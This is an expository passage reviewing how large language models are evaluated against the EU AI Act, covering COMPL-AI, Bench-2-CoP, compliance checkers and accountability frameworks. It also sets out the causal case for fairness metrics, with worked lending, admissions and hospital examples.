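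Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems must supply information that helps explain an output, where applicable. Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate tool for explaining what a language model writes, and no rigorous way to measure how explainable its answers are. A model will give reasons for an answer when asked, but those reasons are often an unreliable account of how it reached the answer.

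For the related requirement that people can interpret a system's output, COMPL-AI substitutes calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 48 right, which is 80%. It answers another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The error is:

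0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.06.

A loan officer can use calibration to judge how often to believe a model, but not to learn why the model recommended rejecting a particular applicant. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.98 on calibration under the heading "interpretability", so anyone who reads only the heading will think the model is far easier to understand than the test can show. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that calibration misses other aspects of the requirement.

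GPT-4 Turbo's transparency score of 0.71 has a similar problem. It averages 0.89 for general ability, 0.98 for calibration, 0.97 for saying that it is not human, and 0 for traceability. All 12 models scored 0 for traceability because none came with a built-in watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. Explainability has no test, so it does not affect the average. General ability includes coding and school-level science, which are in the suite because the Act requires providers to document what their models can do, whether the results are good or bad. But COMPL-AI gives better results a higher score, so a secretive company with a strong model can get a higher transparency score than an open company with a weak one.

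One of the transparency tests is much closer to the legal duty. The Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Guldimann and colleagues asked each model 74 yes-or-no questions, some of them misleading, and counted how often it denied being human. Yi-34B, a Chinese open model, denied it only 36% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 59%. Developers can fix these clear failures, although a company could also inform users with an on-screen notice.

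The 12 models also fell short of a perfect score on the fairness tests, scoring between 0.37 and 0.63 on those for discrimination. One of these tests compares the recommendations a model makes to people with different protected characteristics, which comes close to a causal intervention. COMPL-AI has no heading for causal reasoning because the Act does not list it as a requirement. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (Ivanov and Penchev, 2024), which sorts many benchmarks under the European principles, tags one on causal reasoning with robustness, transparency and fairness.

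### The verdict on privacy tests

Under the Act, EU data protection law continues to apply to personal data at every stage of an AI system's life. COMPL-AI tests a model on its own, so for data protection it checks only whether the model can recall personal data from its training, such as the email address that goes with a name. Guldimann and colleagues did not have most of the models' training data, so they used the Pile, a public collection of text that many developers are known to have trained models on.

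All 12 models scored 1. Guldimann and colleagues concluded that such tests of personal data and copyright must rely on unrealistic assumptions when the training data are secret, and that near-perfect scores for every model make the tests "largely ineffective". A model could score 1 because it memorised no personal details, or because it memorised only those of people who were not in the test. Even a valid memorisation test would cover only a small part of data protection law.

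Every model scored 0.99 or 1.00 for privacy and data governance, which also affects the overall ranking. Without that principle, GPT-4 Turbo's average falls from 0.84 to 0.80, and the average for Llama 2-7B, one of the two lowest-ranked models, falls from 0.72 to 0.65. Including a test that finds no problems therefore raises every model's average, and it raises Llama 2-7B's more than GPT-4 Turbo's.

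Guldimann and colleagues also concluded that none of the 12 models fully complied with the Act, mainly because their developers disclosed too little about training. They did not base this conclusion on the benchmark scores, since nobody had set pass marks to determine whether 0.71 for transparency, for example, was legally good enough. The models are now long out of date, and the more lasting result is the list of requirements with weak tests or none.

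### What six popular benchmarks ask about

Another way to find gaps is to sort the questions in existing benchmarks by requirement. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bench-2-CoP*, using the Code of Practice, which spells out the Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models. The code lists 13 capabilities (things a model can do, such as assisting with cyberattacks) and nine propensities (things a model tends to do, such as inventing facts).

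They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, supplied 115,700, and BBQ, a test of social bias, supplied 58,492. The other four benchmarks cover common sense, difficult reasoning, common misconceptions and expert knowledge. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each question with the capabilities and propensities it tests. To check the labels, researchers labelled 597 of the questions by hand. Agreement beyond chance was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect.

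Prandi and colleagues calculated the share of each benchmark's relevant questions that fell into each category, then averaged the shares so that MMLU would not dominate the result. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned hallucination (the invention of facts), 31.2% concerned reliability and 17.2% concerned bias. These figures total more than 100% because one question can fall into several categories.

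| Category in the Code of Practice | Questions, out of 194,955 |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication, self-improvement or self-modification | 0 |
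| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

Some of the large question counts overstate how well the benchmarks cover a risk. More than four-fifths of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where a wrong answer to any factual question counts as a hallucination. But few people would say that a student who misremembers the date of a battle is inventing facts. Only 738 of the questions come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark written to prompt models to repeat falsehoods. Prandi and colleagues also count 844 questions as relevant to losing control of AI systems, but 813 of these are about misalignment with human values, and most of those are philosophy exam questions that test knowledge of ethical theories.

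The hand-labelled sample is also too small to check the rarest categories. The whole collection has only five questions on autonomy, so a sample of 597 would almost certainly contain none. The agreement figures are therefore weak evidence of whether Gemini would correctly label a question on autonomy or on evading oversight. The zeros are still believable, because people writing school or university exams have no obvious reason to ask about self-replication.

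That also limits what we can conclude from the zeros. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks are insufficient, on their own, to prove compliance, and their results support this for the six they studied. Their suggestion that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous capabilities goes further than those results. The six benchmarks mostly test general knowledge and reasoning. Evading oversight takes a series of actions, so testing for it requires a simulated workplace or computer system with oversight to evade, which a multiple-choice question can hardly provide.

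Laboratories do run such tests. Prandi and colleagues mention specialised evaluations, often confidential, by organisations such as METR, which studies how far models can act autonomously, and Apollo Research, which studies deception. They argue that private tests give the public no standardised evidence, which is a fair point about accountability. But their own review of company documents shows that OpenAI and Anthropic report using biosecurity tests from SecureBio, which are not among the six benchmarks. The figure of 17 questions on chemical, biological and similar threats therefore leaves out even tests that companies had publicly named.

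Privacy does not appear in the results of *Bench-2-CoP* because it is not among the code's 22 capabilities and propensities. COMPL-AI used a list that does include privacy, and it found that the privacy tests were weak. Someone who read only *Bench-2-CoP* might think privacy was not one of the gaps.

### Compliance checkers

Many small companies have no lawyer who can interpret the EU AI Act and no engineer to run benchmarks. Some turn to compliance checkers, free online tools that take a description of an AI system and report which parts of the Act apply. By one traffic estimate, the most popular had 344,000 visits in May 2026. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 such tools and studied 12. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two, including COMPL-AI, analyse technical material.

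| Part of the Act | Checkers that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | 10 |
| Deciding whether a system is high-risk | 10 |
| Duties to tell people about AI and AI-made content | 9 |
| Risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight, robustness and other duties for high-risk systems | 4 or 5 for each duty |
| Assessing the effects on fundamental rights | 3 |

The checkers are much better at identifying high-risk systems than at showing whether they meet the requirements for such systems. Tao and colleagues explain that a few questions are enough to classify most systems. For example, a company knows whether its software ranks job applicants. But it has to collect evidence to show whether its training data are representative or whether its staff can overrule the software, and someone has to judge that evidence.

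Even these counts overstate how much is tested, because a tool can be credited with covering a legal duty that it doesn't test. Tao and colleagues credit COMPL-AI with covering the Act's article on human oversight, but COMPL-AI cites that article under interpretability, which it tests by measuring calibration.

To see what users receive, Tao and colleagues ran six imaginary systems, including a CV-screening tool, a spam filter and a workplace emotion-recognition system, through the eight questionnaires. In the resulting 48 reports, an average of 65% of sentences contained a hedging word such as "may" or "likely". Of the 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 gave no specific instruction. A typical example was a sentence telling the user to follow the transparency obligations in Article 50 without explaining how. These word counts are a rough guide, and some hedging is right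 when the law depends on facts the checker does not have.

Some tools also made plain errors. One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban covers only its use by law enforcement in public places. One chatbot wrongly classified a system as banned when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot corrected the same kind of mistake only after the user objected, and an objection to a correct answer might have changed that answer too.

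None of the 12 checkers tested whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. Tao and colleagues warn that companies may wrongly believe they comply. This is plausible, but the study examined only the tools and their reports, so it does not show how often companies make this mistake.

### Accountability and transparency as relationships

TrustLLM defines transparency and accountability but scores neither. Two studies from 2026, one on accountability and one on transparency, help explain why. Each defines its subject as a relationship, not as a property of the model alone.

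In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models. They use a definition from political science, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If a hospital uses a chatbot to summarise patient records and a summary omits an allergy, the hospital is the actor and a health regulator could be the forum. Publishing a document about the chatbot would make the hospital more transparent, but the hospital would not be accountable if nobody could question it or require it to correct the problem.

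The review divides accountability into five parts: disclosure and justification, oversight, organisational roles, professional duty, and enforcement and redress. The studies it covers gave the least attention to enforcement and redress, which matters most to someone the system has already harmed. The review lists eight public datasets and resources for evaluating accountability, which cover invented facts, bias and security. All of them measure a model's output, so they don't show whether human reviewers really examine that output or whether an incident leads to any change.

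LAAF is a proposal for assigning responsibility at four levels: the model, the application built around it, human review, and the organisation's governance. Each level has suggested indicators and named people or bodies who must answer for it. For human review, the indicators include how often reviewers override the system and how long they spend on each case. These figures would be useful but hard to interpret. A reviewer who never overrides the system may be getting excellent advice or may be approving everything without reading it. To tell the difference, an auditor would need to know how many of the approved outputs were wrong.

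Chaturvedi and colleagues describe LAAF as a synthesis of the literature, not a validated tool. They propose four criteria for evaluating it and say that no instrument yet exists for any of them. LAAF assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, so it does not yet fit AI agents that act on their own. In their map of current law, they incorrectly write that the Act's high-risk duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but that start date was postponed.

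Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-FACETS*, treat transparency as depending on who receives the information. A list of word probabilities that is clear to an engineer may mean nothing to a compliance officer. Their free software therefore recommends different measurements to three kinds of user. Engineers can see each word coloured by the probability the model gave it, to find where the model may have been guessing. Specialists, such as pharmacologists, can compare scores from several language models acting as judges. Compliance officers can check what share of an answer's claims the source documents support, and export the results for an audit.

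LLM-FACETS runs in a web browser and requires no programming. Many evaluation tools create a privacy problem by sending the text under test, which may contain medical or legal records, to an outside company. LLM-FACETS calculates its simpler metrics on the user's own server. When it needs an outside model as a judge, it can first replace names and other identifying details in the text.

Lucas and colleagues ran 267 checks on the code. The metrics with fixed formulas matched standard software to within 0.00001, and scores from language-model judges varied little over five repeated runs. These checks show that the software calculates what it is supposed to, but not that a compliance officer can understand the result. The paper illustrates its three kinds of user with imagined scenarios and does not study real users.

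One of those scenarios contains a mistake that shows why a user study matters. The software's faithfulness score is the share of an answer's claims that its sources support. The scenario describes an answer with five claims, three of them unsupported, and a score of 0.6. By the paper's definition, a score of 0.6 means that three of the five claims are supported. If specialists can misread the score, a compliance officer could too. The three user groups also leave out the people the system affects, such as a patient who wants to know why a triage assistant told them to wait.

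### Requirements that a model cannot meet alone

Better tests may close some of these gaps. A more demanding privacy test could separate models that now all score 1, and laboratories already have ways to test whether models evade oversight. Other gaps will remain even with better benchmarks, because the requirements concern an organisation, a particular use of the system, or a relationship between people. The table gives examples and the kind of evidence that would help show whether each requirement is met.

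| Requirement | What it depends on | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | How a particular workplace uses the system | How many wrong outputs reviewers catch, including some planted by testers |
| Correctable outcomes | How a particular workplace uses the system | How many wrong decisions people get reversed, and how quickly |
| Staff knowledge of AI, which the Act calls AI literacy | The organisation | Whether staff can say when the system is likely to fail |
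| Explainability | The operator and the person who needs the explanation | Whether that person can use it to check or challenge a decision |
| Accountability | The organisation and those who can call it to account | Whether complaints lead to corrections, compensation or penalties |

Suppose two hospitals use the same model to decide which patients a doctor should see first. In one, a nurse reads each recommendation, has time to question it, and can change the order. In the other, the software sets the order and nobody looks at it until a patient complains. The model would have the same benchmark scores in both hospitals, but only the first has meaningful human oversight. Either hospital could also change its oversight without changing the model.

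COMPL-AI is right to measure calibration, which is relevant to oversight. If a model's stated confidence is misleading, the nurse will find it harder to know which recommendations to question. But even with a well-calibrated model, the nurse may still lack the time or authority to disagree.

Some methods assess an AI system in the whole setting where it is used. Ivanov and Penchev describe one called Z-Inspection, in which a team from several disciplines works through realistic scenarios, compares claims about the system with the evidence, and relates any problems to the European principles. This can cover oversight and accountability in a way that a benchmark cannot, but it is slower and depends on the team's judgement. The findings apply to one system in one place, so they cannot easily be used to rank 12 models.

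## The theoretical case that trust metrics need causal models

A complete record of an AI system's decisions is not enough to answer some questions about it, such as whether an applicant was denied a loan because of their ethnicity. The record shows who applied and who got a loan, but the answer depends on what would have happened to the same person if their ethnicity had been different. Since 2016, several groups of researchers have argued that evaluators need a causal model to answer such questions. The model consists of a causal graph and, for some purposes, equations that state how each variable depends on its causes. Critics mostly accept the logic but doubt that anyone can draw the right graph or that causal methods work better in practice.

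### One set of data, two explanations

Suppose a lender receives applications from 100 people in group A and 100 in group B. Based on their applications, 60 people in group A and 40 in group B appear well qualified, and the lender approves exactly those people.

In one possible world, group membership affects qualifications. Colleges reject some members of group B because of their group, so those people lack the certificates that the lender looks for. If everyone in group B had belonged to group A from the start, 60% of them would have been well qualified instead of 40%, so changing their group would shift approval by 20 percentage points.

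In another possible world, group and qualifications are linked only because both depend on the region where people grew up. Region affects which group people belong to, as it might if the groups were religions or first languages. The North also has better colleges, so 70% of its people are well qualified, whatever their group, compared with 20% in the South.

| | From the North | From the South | Total well qualified |
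|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 people, 56 well qualified | 20 people, 4 well qualified | 60 |
| Group B | 40 people, 28 well qualified | 60 people, 12 well qualified | 40 |

Here, changing someone's group without changing where they grew up has no effect on their qualifications, so approval shifts by nothing.

The lender's file lists each person's group, qualifications and decision. It is identical in both worlds, so any observational metric computed from it is identical too. In both, the demographic parity gap is 20 points and the ratio of approval rates is 0.67. Adding a column for who repaid would distinguish the worlds only if repayment differed between them, and it might not.

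The two worlds differ in how people got their qualifications, but this lender looks only at the qualifications themselves. Resubmitting an application with only the group changed would not distinguish the worlds either, because the lender's decision would stay the same in both.

An auditor who also records region still needs to know the direction of causation between group and region. In the second world, 70% of northerners in each group get a loan, as do 20% of southerners, so the gap disappears within each region. But the same figures could arise if group membership determined where people lived, for instance because landlords in the North refused to rent to group B. Group would then affect lending through region, and comparing people within a region would hide the effect the auditor was looking for.

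### The original results

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proved a version of this that includes the true outcome. They call a measure "oblivious" if it depends only on how often each combination of group, prediction and outcome occurs. Demographic parity is oblivious, and so is equal opportunity, which their paper introduced.

Hardt and colleagues constructed two scenarios, illustrated here with loans. In the first, group affects whether people repay, and their financial activity reflects whether they do. The most accurate score combines a person's financial activity with their group, or with a stand-in such as the language they speak at home, which looks like profiling. In the second, group affects income, and only income affects the chance of repayment, so the most accurate score is income alone. They chose the probabilities so that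 group, repayment and score have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. The two scores must therefore both pass or both fail any oblivious test. Seeing the scores' inputs doesn't help much without knowing what those inputs mean.

Hardt and colleagues still recommended equal opportunity, partly because outsiders often cannot see a score's inputs. They did not want to rely on subjective interpretations of those inputs.

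In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) require evaluators to judge which variables are "resolving", meaning that the protected attribute's influence on them is acceptable as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows in the causal graph leads to it from the protected attribute without passing through a resolving variable. The researchers proved that no criterion based only on observational data can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor has this flaw.

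The proof is limited because its two graphs produce identical data only through the exact cancellation of certain effects. If an auditor can rule out such coincidences, observed data are sometimes enough. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that exact cancellation arises naturally when people design predictors. The two-region example doesn't depend on cancellation, because the shared cause is missing from the lender's file.

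### Counterfactual fairness

The best-known causal definition of fairness comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Formally, for every possible prediction y and every other group a′:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the protected attribute, X is the person's other recorded attributes, and Ŷ is the prediction. A←a′ means setting A to a′ and letting everything that depends on A change with it. Both sides concern the same person, whose actual values are X = x and A = a.

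Calculating the right-hand side takes three steps. Suppose qualifications are a score equal to 50 + 10 × group + personal factors, where group is 1 for A and 0 for B. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 60, and an applicant from group B scores 57.

1. Infer the personal factors from the record: 57 − 50 = 7.
2. Change the group from 0 to 1 and keep the personal factors at 7.
3. Recalculate the score: 50 + 10 + 7 = 67.

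The applicant would have got the loan if they had been in group A, so the rejection is counterfactually unfair. If the 10 points depended on region instead of group, the score would still be 57 and the rejection would be counterfactually fair.

One way to satisfy the definition is to use only inputs that the protected attribute doesn't affect. Deleting the attribute from the data is not enough, as Kusner and colleagues show with car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more likely to drive aggressively or have accidents. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge them. In a simple linear model, adding race as an input fixes the problem, because the model can then subtract the part of the preference for red that race explains.

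Their policing example shows a weakness in equal opportunity, a fairness metric that relies on recorded outcomes. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, arrest records reflect patrols as much as crime, and someone with no arrests may have committed a crime without being caught. Equalising error rates measured against those records will not remove the bias in them.

Researchers continue to build on the definition. For example, *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends it from single predictions to sets of plausible answers.

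### Fair and unfair paths

Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of the protected attribute as unfair. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, argue that this is often too strict. Their example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Women did slightly better than men within departments, but the university rejected them more often overall because they tended to apply to more competitive departments.

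Invented numbers make the calculation easier to follow. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to a university with two departments. One admits 60% of applicants and the other admits 20%, regardless of gender. If 25 women and 75 men choose the easier department, the university admits 15 + 15 = 30 women and 45 + 5 = 50 men. Chiappa and Gillam's formulas divide the gap of 20 points between two paths:

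- **Direct effect:** the women's admission rate if they had chosen departments as the men did, minus the men's rate, which is 50% − 50% = 0.
- **Indirect effect, through choice of department:** the women's actual rate, minus their rate if they had chosen as the men did, which is 30% − 50% = −20 points.

Path-specific fairness requires the attribute to have no effect along the paths that the evaluator considers unfair. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, write the requirement as:

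E[D(Π, a′) | W] = E[D | W]

D is the decision, Π is the set of unfair paths, and W is the information used to decide which people are alike. D(Π, a′) is the decision that would follow if the attribute were a′ along the unfair paths and kept its real value along the others. E is an average. If every path is unfair and W includes everything on record, the formula becomes counterfactual fairness. *PC-Fairness* (2019) gives another general formula, which covers several causal definitions of fairness for groups and individuals.

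The invented university satisfies path-specific fairness if only the direct path counts as unfair. If staff had steered women away from the easier department, many people would call the indirect path unfair too, and by that standard the university would fail. The graph separates the two paths, but people must decide which of them are unfair.

The calculation also depends on which variables were recorded. If earlier grades affect both the choice of department and the admission decision, but nobody recorded them, ordinary regression cannot separate the direct effect from the indirect one. Chiappa and Gillam suggest that a model that estimates the missing variable might still separate them, but only under further assumptions.

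### What it means to change someone's race

Both definitions depend on what would happen if a person had a different race or gender, and it is unclear what that means. If a Black applicant had been white, they might have grown up elsewhere, gone to a different school and had different friends. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that evaluators must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and how to decide which are closest to the real one.

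Kilbertus and colleagues suggest changing a proxy instead, such as the name on an application. A prediction R does not discriminate through a proxy P if, for any two values p and p′:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

Here "do" means setting the proxy deliberately instead of observing it. Researchers have done this in experiments by changing the names on job applications. The question is narrower than the original one, but people can make the change and observe the result.

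Nilforoshan and colleagues object instead that causal fairness makes a poor rule for decisions. They proved that policies that satisfy the common causal definitions almost always have an alternative that everyone with certain reasonable preferences would favor. A college that followed such a rule in admissions would usually produce fewer graduates and have a less diverse student body than it could otherwise achieve. One prominent definition requires a college to admit all applicants with the same probability, whatever their academic record.

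This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build a causal definition into a system as a strict constraint, but less of a problem for auditing. An auditor can report how much race affects admissions along a certain path without insisting that the college reduce the effect to zero.

### Four demands for stability

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) extend the causal argument from fairness to trustworthiness as a whole. They observe that fairness, privacy, robustness and explainability each require a model's behaviour to stay stable under a different kind of change.

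| Dimension | What changes | What should stay stable |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A protected attribute A | The predictions, either overall or among people with the same outcome |
| Privacy | One person's record, which turns the training data T into T′ | The output of the training method M, so that M(T) and M(T′) have nearly the same distribution |
| Robustness | The environment e, such as the hospital or the population | Performance, so that the model's average loss stays below a limit for every e |
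| Explainability | Inputs or context that should not matter | The prediction f(X), which should still respond in a predictable way when relevant inputs change |

These demands can conflict. For example, privacy methods often add random noise to the data. If they add the same amount everywhere, the useful signal disappears first for small groups, which have less data, and the model becomes less fair. The noise also obscures how inputs relate to outcomes, which makes predictions harder to explain.

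Most of the tension comes from also wanting the model to be accurate. A model that gives every patient the same fixed score is unaffected by changes to a patient's age group or the training data, but it is useless for prediction. Optimizing for accuracy favors any pattern that improves prediction, including patterns that fairness or robustness would rule out.

Binkyte and colleagues propose two remedies. One is selective stability, which means using a causal graph to block only the unacceptable paths and leave the rest alone. The other is to judge models by interventional accuracy. Ordinary accuracy, as they define it, is the average loss on data as they occur:

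E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with X and Y drawn from D

Interventional accuracy has the same formula, but uses data from after a deliberate change I:

E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with X and Y drawn from Dᴵ

Here f is the model, Y is the true outcome and ℓ is the penalty for an error, so lower values of both measures are better. Suppose one model predicts illness partly from the brightness of a hospital's scans and is right for 85 patients in 100, while another uses only blood tests and is right for 80. After the hospital replaces its scanner, the first model is right for only 55, while the second is still right for 80. The first model therefore has higher ordinary accuracy but lower interventional accuracy under this change.

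A model's interventional accuracy depends on which changes the evaluator chooses to consider. A model that stays accurate with a new scanner may fail when a new drug alters blood tests.

Binkyte and colleagues accept that an evaluator with only one requirement may not need a causal model. Ordinary statistical methods can, for example, equalise approval rates on a fixed dataset. They also accept that some conflicts will remain, because people disagree about values or because strong privacy protection reduces accuracy. They argue that a causal graph at least shows where these conflicts come from.

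### The simulated hospital

To illustrate the argument, Binkyte and colleagues generated data on 6,000 imaginary patients in three hospitals. The task was to predict whether a patient would return within 30 days of discharge. Because the researchers wrote the equations that produced the data, they knew the true causal graph.

| Path | Meaning | How a trustworthy model should treat it |
|---|---|---|
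| Age group → laboratory results → readmission | A genuine clinical effect of age | Use it |
| Age group → insurance type → readmission | Insurance acts as an unfair proxy for age | Block it |
| Age group → readmission | A direct effect of age | Block it |
| Hospital → readmission | Real differences in hospital policy | Use it |
| Hospital → image artefact | Marks that vary between hospitals and do not affect readmission | Ignore it |

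They trained five methods on 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest. One caption in the paper mentions six methods, but the text, the list of methods and the results cover five.

| Method | Inputs | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Age group, laboratory results, artefact, insurance | Ordinary logistic regression |
| Privacy | The same four | Adds random noise to every input |
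| Fairness | Laboratory results, artefact, insurance | Penalises differences between the average predictions for the two age groups |
| Partial causal | Laboratory results, artefact, insurance | Trains on data from several hospitals, and on copies of patients with the insurance type redrawn as if they were in the other age group |
| Full causal | Laboratory results, hospital | Uses the graph to choose the inputs |

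The study used five measures:

- **Accuracy** is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who returned than to one who did not.
- **Fairness** depends on how much a prediction changes, on average, when someone switches the patient's insurance type and leaves the other inputs alone.
- **Robustness** is based on the Brier score in a hospital that the model did not see in training. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a prediction of 0.8 for a patient who returned adds 0.04.
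- **Privacy** depends on how well an attacker who sees the laboratory results and the prediction can work out the insurance type. The score is 2 − 2 × the attacker's accuracy, measured in the same way as the model's. It is 1 if the attacker is guessing and 0 if the attacker is always right.
- **Explainability** is the share of the variation in predictions that comes from laboratory results and hospital.

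Averaged over five runs, the full causal method came first on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability, and the partial causal method came first on robustness. The paper shows the scores only in charts. With no intervention, the model was competitive on accuracy but worst on fairness, robustness and privacy. Adding noise to every input greatly reduced accuracy, and the attacker could still recover some insurance types from laboratory results, which are related to insurance through age.

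The fairness method failed in the most instructive way. It almost stopped the model from using insurance, as intended, but it also weakened the legitimate path through laboratory results, because its penalty did not separate that path from the unfair one through insurance. The model's predictions then relied more on the meaningless image artefact. The method would still have looked successful in a toolkit that reported only the fairness score.

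The causal method's better scores are less impressive because they follow from its design. It doesn't take insurance type as an input, so switching the insurance type cannot change its predictions. It also uses only the two inputs that count as legitimate, so its explainability score is 1 by definition. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of explainability favours the causal method and say that a sound test would involve people.

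The causal method's higher accuracy is more surprising, because it ignores insurance type, which does affect readmission in these data. This may be because only the causal method received the hospital as an input. The others had only the artefact, which is a noisy indicator of the hospital. Binkyte and colleagues reply that they chose the hospital as an input because they had the graph. That is fair, but a sensible analyst without a graph might have included it too.

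The privacy and fairness results also overlap because insurance type is both the unfair proxy and the attacker's target, so any method that stops using it improves both scores. Binkyte and colleagues argue that the causal graph lets someone see this in advance. They also point out that other privacy attacks, such as membership inference, could produce a different ranking of the methods.

All the results come from one graph with one set of numbers. Binkyte and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept and leave its generality to future work. The results show that a correct graph can help with several requirements at once, but not how often this happens or how much a partly wrong graph would help.

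### Tests on real data

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of both original results on observational metrics, later helped test whether causal models are more robust in practice. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used 16 real prediction tasks, including hospital readmission. Each dataset covered several domains, such as different populations, so they could train a model in some domains and test it in others.

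The researchers consulted studies and a medical practitioner to decide which inputs cause the outcome. For diabetes, they counted education and former smoking as causes, obesity as a possible cause, and high blood pressure as an effect. For hospital readmission, they judged that five of the 46 inputs were clearly causes and 42 were at least arguably causes. They then trained models on the clear causes, on the arguable causes, and on all the inputs.

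In all 16 tasks, the models that used every input were more accurate than those that used only causes, both in familiar domains and in new ones. Using only causes also did not reduce the accuracy lost in moving to a new domain. Adding effects of the outcome improved performance, much as symptoms help a doctor to recognise an illness even though they don't cause it.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the inputs Nastl and Hardt had classed as causes did not behave like causes. The link between a true cause and its effect should stay the same across domains if no hidden variable interferes. But in the income task, the relationships of place of birth and race with income differed considerably between domains, while many inputs not classed as causes had stable relationships with it.

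Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation with one cause and several other inputs. The model that used all the inputs predicted better when the other inputs kept the same relationship with the outcome, but the model that used only the cause did better when that relationship reversed. Nastl and Hardt had found much the same in their own simulations, where causal inputs gave better predictions only after a large shift.

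The two sides agree on the theory more than the titles of their papers suggest. The reply explains why the causal models did badly, but it also confirms that choosing suitable inputs is hard in practice. Even with expert advice, Nastl and Hardt could not pick a set that behaved as the theory requires. They conclude that supporters of causal methods bear the burden of finding real datasets where the methods succeed, which seems reasonable for claims about robustness.

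Some methods try to avoid the problem by learning without a graph from several environments, such as different hospitals. They use patterns that hold in all the environments, on the assumption that these are probably causal. If there are too few environments, a misleading pattern can hold in every one. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) describes a classifier that satisfies one such stability condition and classifies every example correctly in two training domains, but fails in a third. Binkyte and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that invariant risk minimisation, a well-known method of this type, can miss the best stable predictor when it has too few environments.

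Results on real data are also discouraging. In Nastl and Hardt's tests, such methods usually did no better than standard models trained on the causal inputs. *When Shift Happens* (2025) cites benchmarks in which simple methods match or beat specialised ones, and attributes this to hidden confounding. Binkyte and colleagues use the 2021 proof to argue for benchmarks with more varied environments. Their partial causal method did best on robustness after training on six hospitals, but four of these were invented for the purpose, and real hospitals are harder to add.

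This evidence is about prediction in new settings, so it does not weaken the argument about fairness. A model can be very accurate in every setting and still reject people because of their group.

### What a causal audit would involve

The definitions above imply a procedure, although auditors have not agreed on a standard one. For the lender, it might go as follows.

1. State the change and the result of interest. Here the question is how approval rates would differ if people in group B belonged to group A. If nobody can say what that change means, use a proxy such as a name.
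2. Draw a causal graph with people who know the setting, including some from the groups concerned. Mark the doubtful arrows and any causes that nobody has recorded.
3. Decide which paths are acceptable, and write down who decided and why.
4. Check whether the available data can answer the question. If they cannot, record the missing variable or run an experiment.
5. Estimate the effect along each path.
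6. Repeat the calculation with other plausible graphs and report the range of results.

If region is a shared cause and the auditor has recorded it, the fifth step is simple. Of the 200 applicants, 120 come from the North and 80 from the South, or 60% and 40%. The auditor takes one group's approval rate in each region and weights it by the region's share of all applicants:

0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.50

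The result is 50% for both groups, so the estimated effect of group membership is zero. But if group membership determines where people live, the full effect is the original 20 points. The sixth step would therefore give a range from 0 to 20 points, and an auditor who used only the first graph would miss any effect that runs through housing.

Binkyte and colleagues agree that a wrong graph can lead people to block the wrong effects, but they argue that a partial graph is sometimes enough. They add that experts can combine their knowledge with causal discovery software, which proposes graphs from data, or with suggestions from language models, though these models' causal reasoning is imperfect. Nastl and Hardt's results give little support to causal discovery, because the algorithms they tried either failed to run or chose inputs that worked no better than the researchers' own broader selection.

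Even a rough causal graph can improve simpler tests by showing testers which inputs to change together. *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (2025), an earlier version of the ICML paper, makes a similar point about keeping age and education consistent when altering data to protect privacy.

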